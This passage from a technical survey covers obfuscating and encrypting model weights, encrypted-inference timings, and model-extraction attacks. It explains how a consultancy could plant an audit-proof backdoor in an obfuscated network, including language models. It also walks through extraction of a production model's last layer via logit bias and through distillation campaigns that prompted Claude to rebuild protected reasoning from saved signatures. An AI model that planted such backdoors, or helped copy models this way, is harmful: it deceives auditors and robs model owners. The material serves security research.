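The prototype also left out much of the scheme. According to Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, it hid a single key rather than a whole program, and its homomorphic part handled only linear operations. Suegami also reports that the team found it could not prove one component secure, and warns that the chosen parameters might be too optimistic. The 6 hours therefore cannot be scaled up to estimate how long the full scheme would take.

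The team's roadmap, *Machina iO* from PSE, the foundation's privacy research group, set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026. A table for 64 bits would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows, so this would be the first obfuscation that a table could not replace. Under another version of the roadmap, the team could also meet the target with an estimate of the hardware cost and running time instead of a working program. By then the team had built a circuit for homomorphic multiplication that works with its encodings, and had designed but not built the step that removes accumulated noise.

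Researchers have also improved smaller components. Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Lookup-Table Evaluation over Key-Homomorphic Encodings and KP-ABE for Nonlinear Operations*, found a way to compute on larger digits instead of single bits. Larger digits shrink the circuit for multiplying two numbers, which grows with the square of the number of digits. A 1,000-bit number has only 100 digits in base 1,024. In May 2026, PSE announced a series of articles on homomorphic decryption keys that work only for a particular circuit.

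Even 64 bits would be far too few for the shortcut with a small decryption program. Sora and Enrico note that the lattice-based proofs the program has to check are more than 10 KB long. That is about 80,000 bits, or 1,250 times the 64-bit target, and the ciphertext adds more. Under the roadmap, work on proof checking is due to start at the end of 2026.

### Untested assumptions

Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write that all current lattice-based candidates for iO depend on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which have turned out to be false. The construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai has better-studied foundations, but it uses pairings, which a large quantum computer could break. It is still not known whether any form of iO can resist quantum computers.

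Diamond iO needs two assumptions beyond ordinary learning with errors. The first, evasive learning with errors, is roughly that if certain encodings look random on their own, they still look random to someone who also has the published matrices. Researchers published attacks on some versions of this assumption in 2025, but Suegami argues that rounding or a more careful choice of components prevents them. Suegami and colleagues introduced the second assumption, all-product learning with errors. It is that the encodings of all possible inputs look random together, even though their secrets are products of the same few matrices. They explain why a known attack based on the rank of a matrix does not apply, but this is weak evidence for the assumption because it rules out only one attack.

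*Obfuscation (Part III)* (Vitalik, 2026) describes local mixing, which uses no lattices. It converts the program into reversible gates, adds junk gates and shuffles them, then repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different groups that do the same thing. Reversible gates help because ordinary ones lose information. An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so a long random chain of such gates has only a few possible outputs. Vitalik calls local mixing "a wild and risky bet". No proof connects its security to a well-known mathematical problem, so cryptographers would have to gain confidence in it through years of failed attacks, as they did with hash functions.

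### How small an obfuscated program can be

Lu and colleagues proved the first general limits on how compact iO can be. Unless NP, a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard, turns out to be easy, an efficient iO method must add on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates. For a circuit with a trillion gates, that is about 25 billion more, or 2.5%, ignoring a constant factor. This limit still allows methods much more compact than today's.

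Their other result matters more for models. Suppose a company adds a small private component to a large model with public weights, and wants to obfuscate only the component and let it read the public weights from an ordinary file. Lu and colleagues show that no efficient general method can do this if the obfuscated part must stay small regardless of the file's size, again assuming that NP is hard. The company would have to build the public weights into the obfuscated program. The shortcut with homomorphic encryption does not conflict with this, because it replaces the whole weight file with encrypted data.

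### Backdoors that an auditor cannot find

Hiding a model from its users also hides it from anyone who wants to check it. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of a bank that buys a loan approval model from a consultancy. The consultancy plants a backdoor and sells applicants small changes to their records, such as a slightly different salary, that guarantee approval. The bank's accuracy tests miss the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never trigger it. Without obfuscation, the bank might find a simple backdoor by reading the code.

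Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if iO and one-way functions exist, the consultancy can plant a backdoor in any network it obfuscates, and no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with full access to the obfuscated weights. In a simplified version of the construction, the consultancy adds a rule that approves the loan if the last digits of the application contain a seed that a pseudorandom generator expands into a stored string r. If seeds have 128 bits and r has 256, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a random r almost certainly has no seed. The rule then never applies, the model behaves exactly like the honest one, and iO makes the obfuscated versions of the two indistinguishable. The consultancy then replaces r with a string it generated from a secret seed. No efficient test can distinguish this string from a random one, but the consultancy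 knows the seed that triggers approval.

An applicant who bought this seed could pass it on to others. The backdoors of Kalavasis and colleagues prevent this too, since even someone who has seen many altered applications cannot create a new one. An earlier result by Goldwasser and others, from 2022, covered any network against auditors who can only query it, but only special kinds of models against auditors who can also read the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their construction as purely theoretical, since it needs an obfuscator that can handle a whole network. They extend it to language models under an additional assumption about hiding messages in text.

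The bank could try to erase the trigger by randomly changing the last digits of every application, but Kalavasis and colleagues say an attacker can adapt the backdoor to withstand the defences they discuss. A more direct remedy is for an auditor to inspect the original, unobfuscated weights, repeat the obfuscation with the same random numbers and check that the result matches the file the bank received. The consultancy would have to trust the auditor with the weights.

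## What encrypted inference costs: timed implementations

Obfuscating a whole network is still far from feasible, but language models with 8 billion weights already run under homomorphic encryption. Most of the timed systems encrypt only the user's input and leave the weights readable to the server. Their running times therefore do not cover the joint case, in which the server must also multiply by encrypted weights and two owners must decrypt the answer.

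### Where the time and memory go

Systems for language models typically pack 32,768 numbers into one CKKS ciphertext. With *Cerium*'s settings, a full-size ciphertext is about 24 MB, or 720 bytes per number, whereas an ordinary model stores a number in 2 bytes. Each multiplication uses up part of the ciphertext, until bootstrapping restores its size.

CKKS adds and multiplies slot by slot, but a neuron has to add up numbers from different slots. The server lines them up with rotations, which shift every number in a ciphertext by the same number of slots. Suppose that a ciphertext holds the inputs (5, 6), and that two neurons have the weights (1, 2) and (3, 4):

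| Server's step | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply (5, 6) by (1, 4) | 5 | 24 |
| Rotate to (6, 5) and multiply by (2, 3) | 12 | 15 |
| Add the two results | 17 | 39 |

The sums are correct, since 1·5 + 2·6 = 17 and 3·5 + 4·6 = 39. A rotation also scrambles the key, so the server has to convert the ciphertext back with an evaluation key, which makes rotations one of the slowest operations. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs 9,648 rotations for the matrix products of BERT-Base, an older language model that classifies text, compared with 22,224 for THOR, an earlier system. MOAI needs fewer because it packs 256 texts side by side, so the server can form most sums by adding whole ciphertexts.

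Polynomials have to replace every function that CKKS cannot compute. The hardest is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It requires exponentials and a division. THEMIS, the system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, first shrinks the scores so that a simple polynomial can approximate the exponentials. It then undoes the shrinking by squaring each share and dividing by the sum of the squares, which gives the shares for scores twice as large. For example, shares of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing by their sum, 0.52, gives 0.69 and 0.31. THEMIS repeats this step two to five times per layer and uses another polynomial for the division.

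These polynomials are accurate only within a fixed range, and a wider range needs a higher degree. THEMIS sets each range by running the model on sample texts and adding a 20% margin. An unusual prompt could still produce a value outside the range, where a polynomial can be badly wrong. The server would not detect this because the values are encrypted.

Bootstrapping often takes the most time. It accounts for 104 of the 141 seconds that MOAI takes per text on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). But in THEMIS, bootstrapping takes only 2.3 of the 11.1 seconds for a typical layer, and multiplying by the weights takes about half of that layer's time.

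Encrypted inference also takes a lot of memory, because the server must convert unencrypted weights into polynomials before it can multiply ciphertexts by them. The values in these polynomials repeat in a regular pattern, so *Cerium* stored each repeated value only once. For Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, this reduced the memory needed for the polynomials from 112 TB to 982 GB.

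Each user must also supply evaluation keys. Kun (2026), who works on Google's homomorphic encryption compiler HEIR, puts their size at about 40 GB for the largest of several demonstration models and at hundreds of gigabytes for the leading encrypted language models. At 40 GB each, the keys for a million users would fill 40 petabytes. Kun therefore looks for applications with few simultaneous users.

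### Processing a prompt

A language model first processes the whole prompt and then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of the published timings cover only the first stage. These are the times for a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B and readable weights:

| System | One H100 GPU | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| THOR's method, adapted to Llama | 1,651.9 s | – |
| Cerium | 370 s | 43 s (B200) |
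| THEMIS | 366.4 s | – |
| TurboFHE | 94.5 s | 21.6 s (RTX PRO 6000) |

THEMIS is 4.51 times as fast as the adapted version of THOR. The THEMIS developers made that adaptation, and THOR was designed for the much smaller BERT-Base. The adapted version spent most of its matrix multiplication time converting weights into polynomials, often the same weight repeatedly. THEMIS arranges the data so that several ciphertexts can share one converted weight.

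TurboFHE (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automatically divides the work among several GPUs, but its lead on a single H100 comes mainly from running a different program. When You and colleagues ran Cerium's own Llama program on both systems, each needed about 10.6 seconds per layer on one GPU. The 94.5-second result comes from a program that follows the published method of another system, Sylph. That program puts two public tokens before the private prompt, which keeps later values in a narrower range and so allows polynomials that take less computation.

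Progress on BERT-Base has been even faster. For a 128-token text on one A100, an older GPU, the reported times are 745 seconds for AEGIS, 602 for THOR, 284 for MOAI, 66 for Cerium and 25 for TurboFHE. MOAI's figure is an average over 256 texts processed together, and no results are available until the whole batch finishes, after about 20 hours.

Encryption seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, though the evidence is better for BERT-Base than for Llama. On three language tests, MOAI scored at most 0.2 percentage points lower with encryption than without. For Llama, You and colleagues report a relative error of 0.035% in the model's final internal values. THEMIS's developers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Without encryption, it rose from 12.67 to 12.79 when they replaced the original functions with polynomials. Their only accuracy result with encryption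 is that three runs on one prompt produced the expected next token.

### Generating an answer

To generate a token, the model needs intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) keeps these results in encrypted form so that the server does not have to recompute them. It reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama 3 8B on one A100, with a total length of 512 tokens, a figure obtained by adding up separately timed parts. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take about 2.7 hours.

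Kun adds that all the systems he knows of send the result back to the user after every token. The user decrypts it, picks the token and encrypts the input for the next step. With joint decryption, the model owner would have to provide a partial decryption each time, so a 100-token answer would need 100 partial decryptions. The server could avoid this by choosing tokens under encryption, as in the work of Avitan and colleagues, but that requires further approximations.

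### Compared with ordinary inference

Kun reports that a three-layer network for detecting credit card fraud, run on a single processor thread, takes 2 seconds on encrypted data and about 0.5 milliseconds on unencrypted data, a 4,000-fold slowdown. The network is small enough to need no bootstrapping, its weights are readable, and the 2 seconds exclude key generation and network traffic. Kun also reports that a recommendation model takes about 500 milliseconds with encryption on a GPU and 10 milliseconds without encryption on an ordinary processor, so the 50-fold slowdown does not compare the same hardware.

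Encrypted inference on Llama 3 8B with *Cerium* took 370 seconds on one H100, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.03 seconds it took without encryption. Eight B200s reduced the encrypted time to 43 seconds, about 2,000 times as long as unencrypted inference on one B200.

Adding more GPUs helps less and less, because they have to exchange data. On five kinds of hardware, eight GPUs ran TurboFHE's Llama program less than four times as fast as one. Chips designed for homomorphic encryption could do better. *Cerium* compares its eight B200s with the simulated performance of several such designs. Cerium roughly matches CraterLake, while the fastest design, the eight-chip Cinnamon, would be 4.4 times as fast as Cerium. But these designs cannot handle models larger than their memory, which rules out Llama 3 8B. HEIR's developers plan to support accelerators from Niobium, Cornami and Optalysys, but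 Kun expects GPUs and Google's AI chips to be crucial until special-purpose chips are available in large numbers.

The delay is acceptable for some uses. Kun suggests that a manufacturer could remotely diagnose a machine it sold to a factory without the factory revealing its production data. In this case, both the data and the diagnostic model are valuable, there are few users, and the report isn't urgent.

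### What encrypting the weights adds

To multiply a two-part ciphertext by an unencrypted weight, the server computes two polynomial products. If the weight is also a two-part ciphertext, the server computes four and usually has to relinearize the result. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), homomorphic multiplication and the steps that follow it often take up most of the running time. If the two owners use separate keys, each rotation also requires one conversion per key.

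A server that can read the weights can also take shortcuts. *ENSI* (2025) uses a model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so a neuron with the weights (1, 0, −1) computes x₁ − x₃ without multiplying. A server that cannot see the weights would have to carry out all three multiplications.

MOAI's timings give a rough idea of the difference, because a language model's attention step already multiplies encrypted matrices by each other. One such product took 8.55 seconds. A product with readable weights took 10.2 seconds but involved 18 times as many elementary multiplications, so each multiplication took about 15 times as long when both matrices were encrypted. For two later products on smaller ciphertexts, each took about 4 times as long.

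Products with readable weights take 26 of MOAI's 141 seconds. If encrypting the weights made these products 4 to 15 times as slow, the total would rise to between about 220 and 500 seconds. This estimate is rough because the attention products include rotations that another layout might avoid.

### The three arrangements of slytHErin

Intoci, Sav and colleagues (2023), in *slytherin*, measured the effect of encrypting the weights directly. Their system, slytHErin, supports three arrangements:

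- The client encrypts its data, and the model owner runs a readable model on it.
- The model owner encrypts the model and sends it to the client, which runs it on its own unencrypted data.
- Several model owners hold a model encrypted under a joint key. The client encrypts its data under the same key, and the owners convert the result so that only the client can decrypt it.

In the second arrangement, the client ends up with an answer that only the model owner can decrypt, but the owner should not see it. Intoci and colleagues solve this with oblivious decryption, in which the client adds a second layer of encryption before asking the owner to remove the first.

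In an example using the toy scheme with modulus 97 and scaling factor 24, the owner's secret is 11 and the encrypted answer is (69, 7). This decrypts to 2, because 69 + 7·11 is 49 modulo 97, and 49/24 rounds to 2. The client picks a one-time secret, 6, and a random number, 10. It computes −10·6 plus a noise of 1, which is 38 modulo 97. Adding 38 to the first part of the ciphertext gives 10 modulo 97, so the client sends (10, 7). The owner computes 10 + 7·11 = 87 and returns it. The client adds 10·6 = 60 and gets 147, which is 50 modulo 97, and 50/24 rounds to 2. The owner learns nothing from the 87 because it does not know the client's 60. The owner should still add smudging noise before replying, to protect its key.

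Intoci and colleagues timed all three arrangements on a 50-layer network for handwritten digits with about a million weights:

| Model | Data | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Encrypted | 4.26 |
| Encrypted | Readable | 4.62 |
| Encrypted, three model owners | Encrypted | 2.09 |

For a batch of 585 images, the first arrangement took 2,497 seconds and the second took 2,700, about 8% longer (the paper gives 7%). The third run took 614 seconds, but its time per image implies a batch of only about 293, so comparing times per image is fairer.

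The small difference between the first two arrangements is surprising. The client's data are unencrypted in the second, but this makes only the first layer faster. After that, the client multiplies encrypted intermediate values by encrypted weights. Intoci and colleagues do not break down the running time. The likely explanation is that both arrangements need similar rotations, polynomials and bootstrapping, which take most of the time. With about 20,000 weights per layer, multiplying by the weights is a small part of the work. An implementation can also add up many products and relinearize only the sum.

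The third arrangement is faster because the owners replace the long computation of ordinary bootstrapping with a collective refresh, like the one in HE-OFT, that takes one round of messages. On a smaller network, the time rose from 246 seconds with three owners to 354 seconds with twenty.

This advantage may have disappeared on modern hardware. Intoci and colleagues used ordinary processors and a network with an average delay of 20 milliseconds. A single H100 running *Cerium* now bootstraps a ciphertext in 19.5 milliseconds, slightly less than the average delay for the owners' messages to arrive. Refreshing many ciphertexts in one round would still help if the network could carry the data quickly enough.

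The third arrangement is close to a joint system for a model owner and a data owner, but the client does not hold a share of the joint key. If all the model owners colluded, they could decrypt the client's data. Giving the client a share would prevent this, but the client would then have to take part in every joint refresh.

### Encrypted weights in large models

The 8% figure probably does not apply to large language models. A layer of Llama 3 8B has more than 200 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as a layer of the slytHErin network. Multiplying by the weights already takes about half the time in THEMIS, so slowing those multiplications would have a much larger effect.

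Encrypting the weights would also increase storage. Cerium compresses its weights from 112 TB to 982 GB by using repeated values, but encryption would turn those into random-looking numbers that don't repeat. A ciphertext also has two polynomials where an encoded plaintext has one, so the uncompressed 112 TB would become about 224 TB. Storing each weight only once would take a few terabytes, but the server would then have to create the repeated copies with rotations.

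With encrypted weights, MOAI's layout would be impractical for the same reason. MOAI multiplies whole ciphertexts by single weights, so each of the roughly 85 million weights in BERT-Base's layers would need its own ciphertext. At more than 1 MB each, these ciphertexts would take up over 85 TB. An efficient system with encrypted weights would need a different layout from the start.

In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed such layouts for a model with some encrypted weights. FELID fine-tunes a two-layer relative of BERT on a client's encrypted data. The server can read most of the model, but the newly trained parts (small additions to each layer and a final classifier) stay encrypted under the client's key. One training step on 16 examples took 650.6 seconds on an H200, with about 372 seconds spent running the model and the rest updating it.

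This protects the client's training results from the server, but it does not protect a model owner from the client, who can decrypt the new weights. FELID shows that a language model can compute with a mixture of readable and encrypted weights. The sizes of its matrices imply about 600,000 encrypted weights, less than a ten-thousandth of the total in Llama 3 8B.

### What the timings leave out

Joint decryption may need more precision than these systems provide. Cerium's bootstrapping keeps about 20 bits of precision, so smudging noise that follows the cautious guideline would make the answer unrecoverable. Larger parameters would prevent this, but the table's running times for Llama do not include the extra time they would take.

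Benchmarks also cannot show whether a system is secure against malicious parties. Cerium, THEMIS, Cachemir and slytHErin all assume that everyone follows the protocol, as everyone does in a timed run. In slytHErin's second arrangement, a dishonest client could carry out the Silver Platter attack without an accomplice, because it already holds the encrypted weights. It would add its one-time layer to a weight and send that instead of an answer. A proof of correct computation would prevent this, but the client would need time to produce it, in addition to the 4.62 seconds per image.

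## Copying a model from its answers: extraction experiments

Even a client who follows every rule sees the model's answers, which depend on the weights, so encrypting the weights cannot stop the answers from leaking information about them. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) note in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that designers of secure inference openly exclude this leak from their guarantees and often assume it is small. Their attack treats the model as a black box that takes inputs and returns outputs, so it applies in principle to encrypted inference, obfuscated programs and ordinary paid services.

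### A linear model in d + 1 questions

The simplest model computes f(x) = w·x + b, with d weights and one added constant b, called the bias. Each answer gives the customer one linear equation, and there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen questions are enough. An input of all zeros returns b. An input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere returns wᵢ + b. For a model with the weights 4 and 1 and a bias of 3:

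| Input | Answer | The customer calculates |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | bias = 3 |
| (1, 0) | 7 | first weight = 7 − 3 = 4 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | second weight = 4 − 3 = 1 |

Any d + 1 inputs are enough if their equations are independent, so the questions can look like normal use. A clinic that uses a linear score of nine tumour measurements could work out the whole model from ten ordinary patients. If the model returns a probability p, as logistic regression does, the clinic first computes ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals w·x + b.

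### What counts as a copy

**Exact recovery** means obtaining the weights themselves. For most networks this is possible only up to changes that don't affect the answers, such as renumbering the neurons in a layer, or doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it.

A **functional copy** gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov measure this with two numbers. A copy g of the model f is (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if

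Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

so the answers differ by more than ε on at most a share δ of the inputs.

A **competitive copy** only has to do the job about as well as the original, and may make different mistakes. This is usually enough for a rival company, and when the model is large, it is much easier to achieve than a copy that makes the same mistakes.

### Where a neuron switches on

Many networks use an activation called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its answers follow straight lines with bends where a neuron switches on or off. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

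f = 3·max(0, 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 8) + 5·max(0, x₁ + x₂).

A customer who does not know these numbers keeps x₂ at 1 and raises x₁ step by step:

| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 5 | 10 | 15 | 26 | 37 |

The answer rises by 5 per step up to x₁ = 2 and by 11 after that. The slope changes by 6, which is the first neuron's weight for x₁ times its outgoing weight, 2·3. The customer then keeps x₁ at 2 and varies x₂. The answers for x₂ = 0, 1 and 2 are 10, 15 and 32, so the slope rises by 12, from 5 to 17, which is 4·3. The second neuron is on throughout and adds the same slope on both sides of the bend, so it cancels out when the slopes are subtracted.

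The bend at (2, 1) gives the remaining constant, so the customer can write the first neuron as 6·max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 4), which is the same function as the original. It takes further work to determine on which side of a bend the neuron is active and whether its weights are positive or negative, because the bend alone does not show this. After finding every neuron in the first layer, the attacker can compute that layer without querying the model and repeat the attack on the next one.

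### From a few hundred weights to a million

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov ran this attack on networks of several sizes:

| Inputs, hidden neurons, outputs | Weights | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 + 10, 1 | 210 | 66,000 |
| 80, 40 + 20, 1 | 4,020 | 371,000 |
| 784, 32, 1 | 25,120 | 602,000 |
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | 2.97 million |

The largest copy took less than an hour to make, and its answers differed from the original's by at most about 2⁻²⁵, or 0.00000003, on any input. An earlier attack by Rolnick and Kording needed about 4.2 million queries to copy the network with 210 weights.

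The earlier attack took exponentially longer as the number of neurons grew. Canales-Martínez and colleagues described an attack that needs only polynomially many queries and polynomial computing time in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023). They demonstrated it on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.2 million weights, which classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset.

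The 2020 attack assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input and sees the full output to 64-bit precision. Researchers have since been relaxing these assumptions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), for example, deals with convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker does not know.

Only the assumption that the network is piecewise linear seemed fundamental to Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov. Encrypted networks often break this assumption because CKKS uses smooth polynomials in place of the piecewise linear ReLU. This side effect of the encryption doesn't guarantee protection, since anyone can recover a polynomial from enough of its values. The digit classifier that Chen and colleagues ran under joint decryption squares its values twice, so it is a polynomial of degree 4 in 784 inputs, with up to 16 billion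 coefficients. Finding them one by one would take that many answers, but they all derive from about 54,800 weights, so a more efficient attack might need far fewer. At the CRYPTO conference in August 2026, Asselineau and others presented an extraction attack on deep networks with non-linear activations.

The networks that run quickly under encryption are also small enough for this kind of attack. At 1.8 seconds per image, the speed of that classifier in 2019, three million queries would take about two months on a single processor thread. Newer hardware would shorten this considerably.

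### When only labels come back

A provider that returns only the label, such as "benign" or "malignant", and withholds the score barely protects a linear model from being copied. Suppose the label is positive when 4x₁ + x₂ − 8 is above zero. A customer can keep x₂ at 0 and repeatedly halve the range of x₁ in which the label changes, and so find that it changes at x₁ = 2. The same search with x₁ at 0 shows that it changes at x₂ = 8. These two points determine the boundary, and 20 questions are enough to narrow each one down to a millionth of the starting range. The overall scale of the weights stays unknown, but it doesn't affect the labels.

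*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) gave the first attack that in theory produces a functional copy of a ReLU network from labels alone. For a network with 100,000 weights, the attack took several hours on one processor core. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others followed with *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). Ito, Miura and Todo disputed the polynomial-time claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), finding that the attack can become exponentially harder as networks get deeper. Depth therefore looks like a better obstacle than hiding a model's output scores, at least for now, though work on label-only attacks has continued, most recently in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026).

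Returning only the few highest scores protects the model even less. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), which studied a close relative of ReLU, found that the number of scores returned does not significantly affect how hard the attack is.

### The last layer of a production language model

None of these attacks works on a large language model, for reasons that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues list in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The inputs are words, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts. The models use other activations and components, such as attention, that the attacks cannot handle. They are also thousands of times larger, and their outputs have limited precision.

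Carlini and colleagues therefore started with a language model's last step, which multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W to get one score for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the internal list. In LLaMA 7B, for example, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096.

Suppose instead that h is 2, there are three tokens, and the third score is always the first plus twice the second. Two prompts might return the scores (1, 1, 3) and (2, 0, 2). A third prompt returns (0, 3, 6), which is 3 times the first answer minus 1.5 times the second. Every later answer is a combination of the first two, so the attacker can infer that h is 2. The first two answers also reveal W, up to an unknown 2-by-2 matrix. More queries would not determine that matrix, because the earlier layers could offset a change in it, leaving every answer the same.

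OpenAI's service did not return all the scores. It gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues pushed four tokens at a time into the top five beside a fixed reference token, read off the four differences and repeated this until they had the whole list. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on several of its models:

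| Model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were exactly right. To protect the weights, the team did not extract the layer itself from the two gpt-3.5 models. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer. Before publication, they informed the affected providers, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

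Encrypted inference could make extraction possible again, and easier. If the user decrypts the full list of scores after every token, they don't need the bias trick. Carlini and colleagues include this case only as an introductory example, because no production service they knew of returned all the scores. For a private model with an h of 4,096, slightly more than 4,096 lists would be enough for the attack. At the speed Yu and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B, 1.61 minutes per token, collecting them would take under five days. Choosing the token under encryption, as Avitan and colleagues do, would prevent this.

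### Distillation

Distillation needs neither the weights nor precise scores. The copier sends many prompts to a strong model and trains another model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. By September the numbers were far higher, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

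| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and said the targets included variants of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. They described distillation as the core of these companies' model development rather than a supplement to it.

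The accusations come from a competitor and its government, both of which have an interest in the conclusion. The exchange counts measure how much the companies collected but not how much it improved their models.

Many of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes out before an answer, which are especially useful for training. Anthropic returned a "thinking signature" in place of the full text, which its servers could use to look the text up later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and prompted Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. This worked without breaking any encryption because Claude could read the protected text and would pass it on, like a key holder who decrypts on request.

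There is little public evidence on how closely such copies match the original. *AI-assisted annotations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's February announcement, cites a 2023 warning by Gudibande and others that imitation models pick up the original's style but not its ability, and barely close the gap on unfamiliar tasks. That warning predates the large-scale collection of reasoning text. In its September report, Anthropic says that distillation gave significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the collected exchanges contain little about them. The report gives no test scores for these experiments, so they support the claim that distillation works but not an estimate of how much of the original's ability a copier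 gets.

### What the defences cost

Hiding probabilities makes the attack on the last layer more expensive without stopping it. These are the average numbers of queries that Carlini and colleagues needed to recover one score, and the precision they achieved:

| What the service offers | Queries per score | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities and a free choice of bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
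| Top log-probability only, bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No probabilities, free choice of bias | 3.7 | 18.0 |

When the answers don't include probabilities, the attack takes about 15 times as many queries. Removing the bias option would block every tested version of the attack, but customers also use the option for legitimate purposes, such as restricting what the model can write. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of those uses and still prevent the attack.

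A provider can also add **noise** to the scores, which makes them less useful to everyone. If the noise is fresh each time, an attacker can reduce it by repeating a question and averaging the answers. Each extra bit of precision takes four times as many repetitions, so ten bits take about a million. Rounding the scores protects the model less than one might expect. If the linear model above rounded its answers to whole numbers, a customer could enter 1,000 instead of 1 and still find the first weight to within a thousandth. A real service can restrict the range of inputs, but *Output rounding is not a free defense against cryptanalytic neural network extraction*, by Noman and others, reaches a similar conclusion for neural networks.

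**Rate limits** are less effective when an attacker uses multiple accounts. To hide the size of the last layer, a provider would have to cap the number of biased queries about any one prompt across all its customers, and so keep a shared record of their queries. Distillation is even harder to limit this way. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account, which a legitimate customer running automated software could easily send.

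Anthropic and the US agencies therefore put more weight on detection. A single distillation prompt can look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts form a pattern. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says this figure refers to reasoning tokens, so a copier who trains on final answers alone may be much less affected. If the same percentages applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would still get through. The upper figure is close to the total for all three companies in February.

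Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false positive rate below 0.1%, so the measured effect on other customers is small, but it adds that customers may have to pay for requests that the system wrongly blocks. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then receive worse answers without any error message, which in medicine would be more dangerous than a refusal.

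### Queries the provider cannot read

Encrypting the prompts would hide much of the evidence that detection relies on. Homomorphic encryption is randomised, so ten thousand copies of one prompt would all produce different ciphertexts, and the provider could not see that a customer was repeating a prompt or requesting reasoning each time. It would still see accounts, payments, network addresses, timing and volume, and Anthropic attributed the February campaigns mainly through such traces. But the proxy services that resell access hide distillation traffic among unrelated requests, and the provider could use the content of unencrypted prompts to help separate the two.

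The provider could run its abuse detector on the encrypted prompt, but the result would be encrypted too, and the customer would have to help decrypt it. A functional key would let the provider read the result, as in the spam filter example, but practical schemes support only linear and quadratic functions, which are probably too simple for an abuse detector.

Under joint decryption, the model owner still has one defence, which is to count its partial decryptions and stop at an agreed number. The owner would not have this defence with an obfuscated model.

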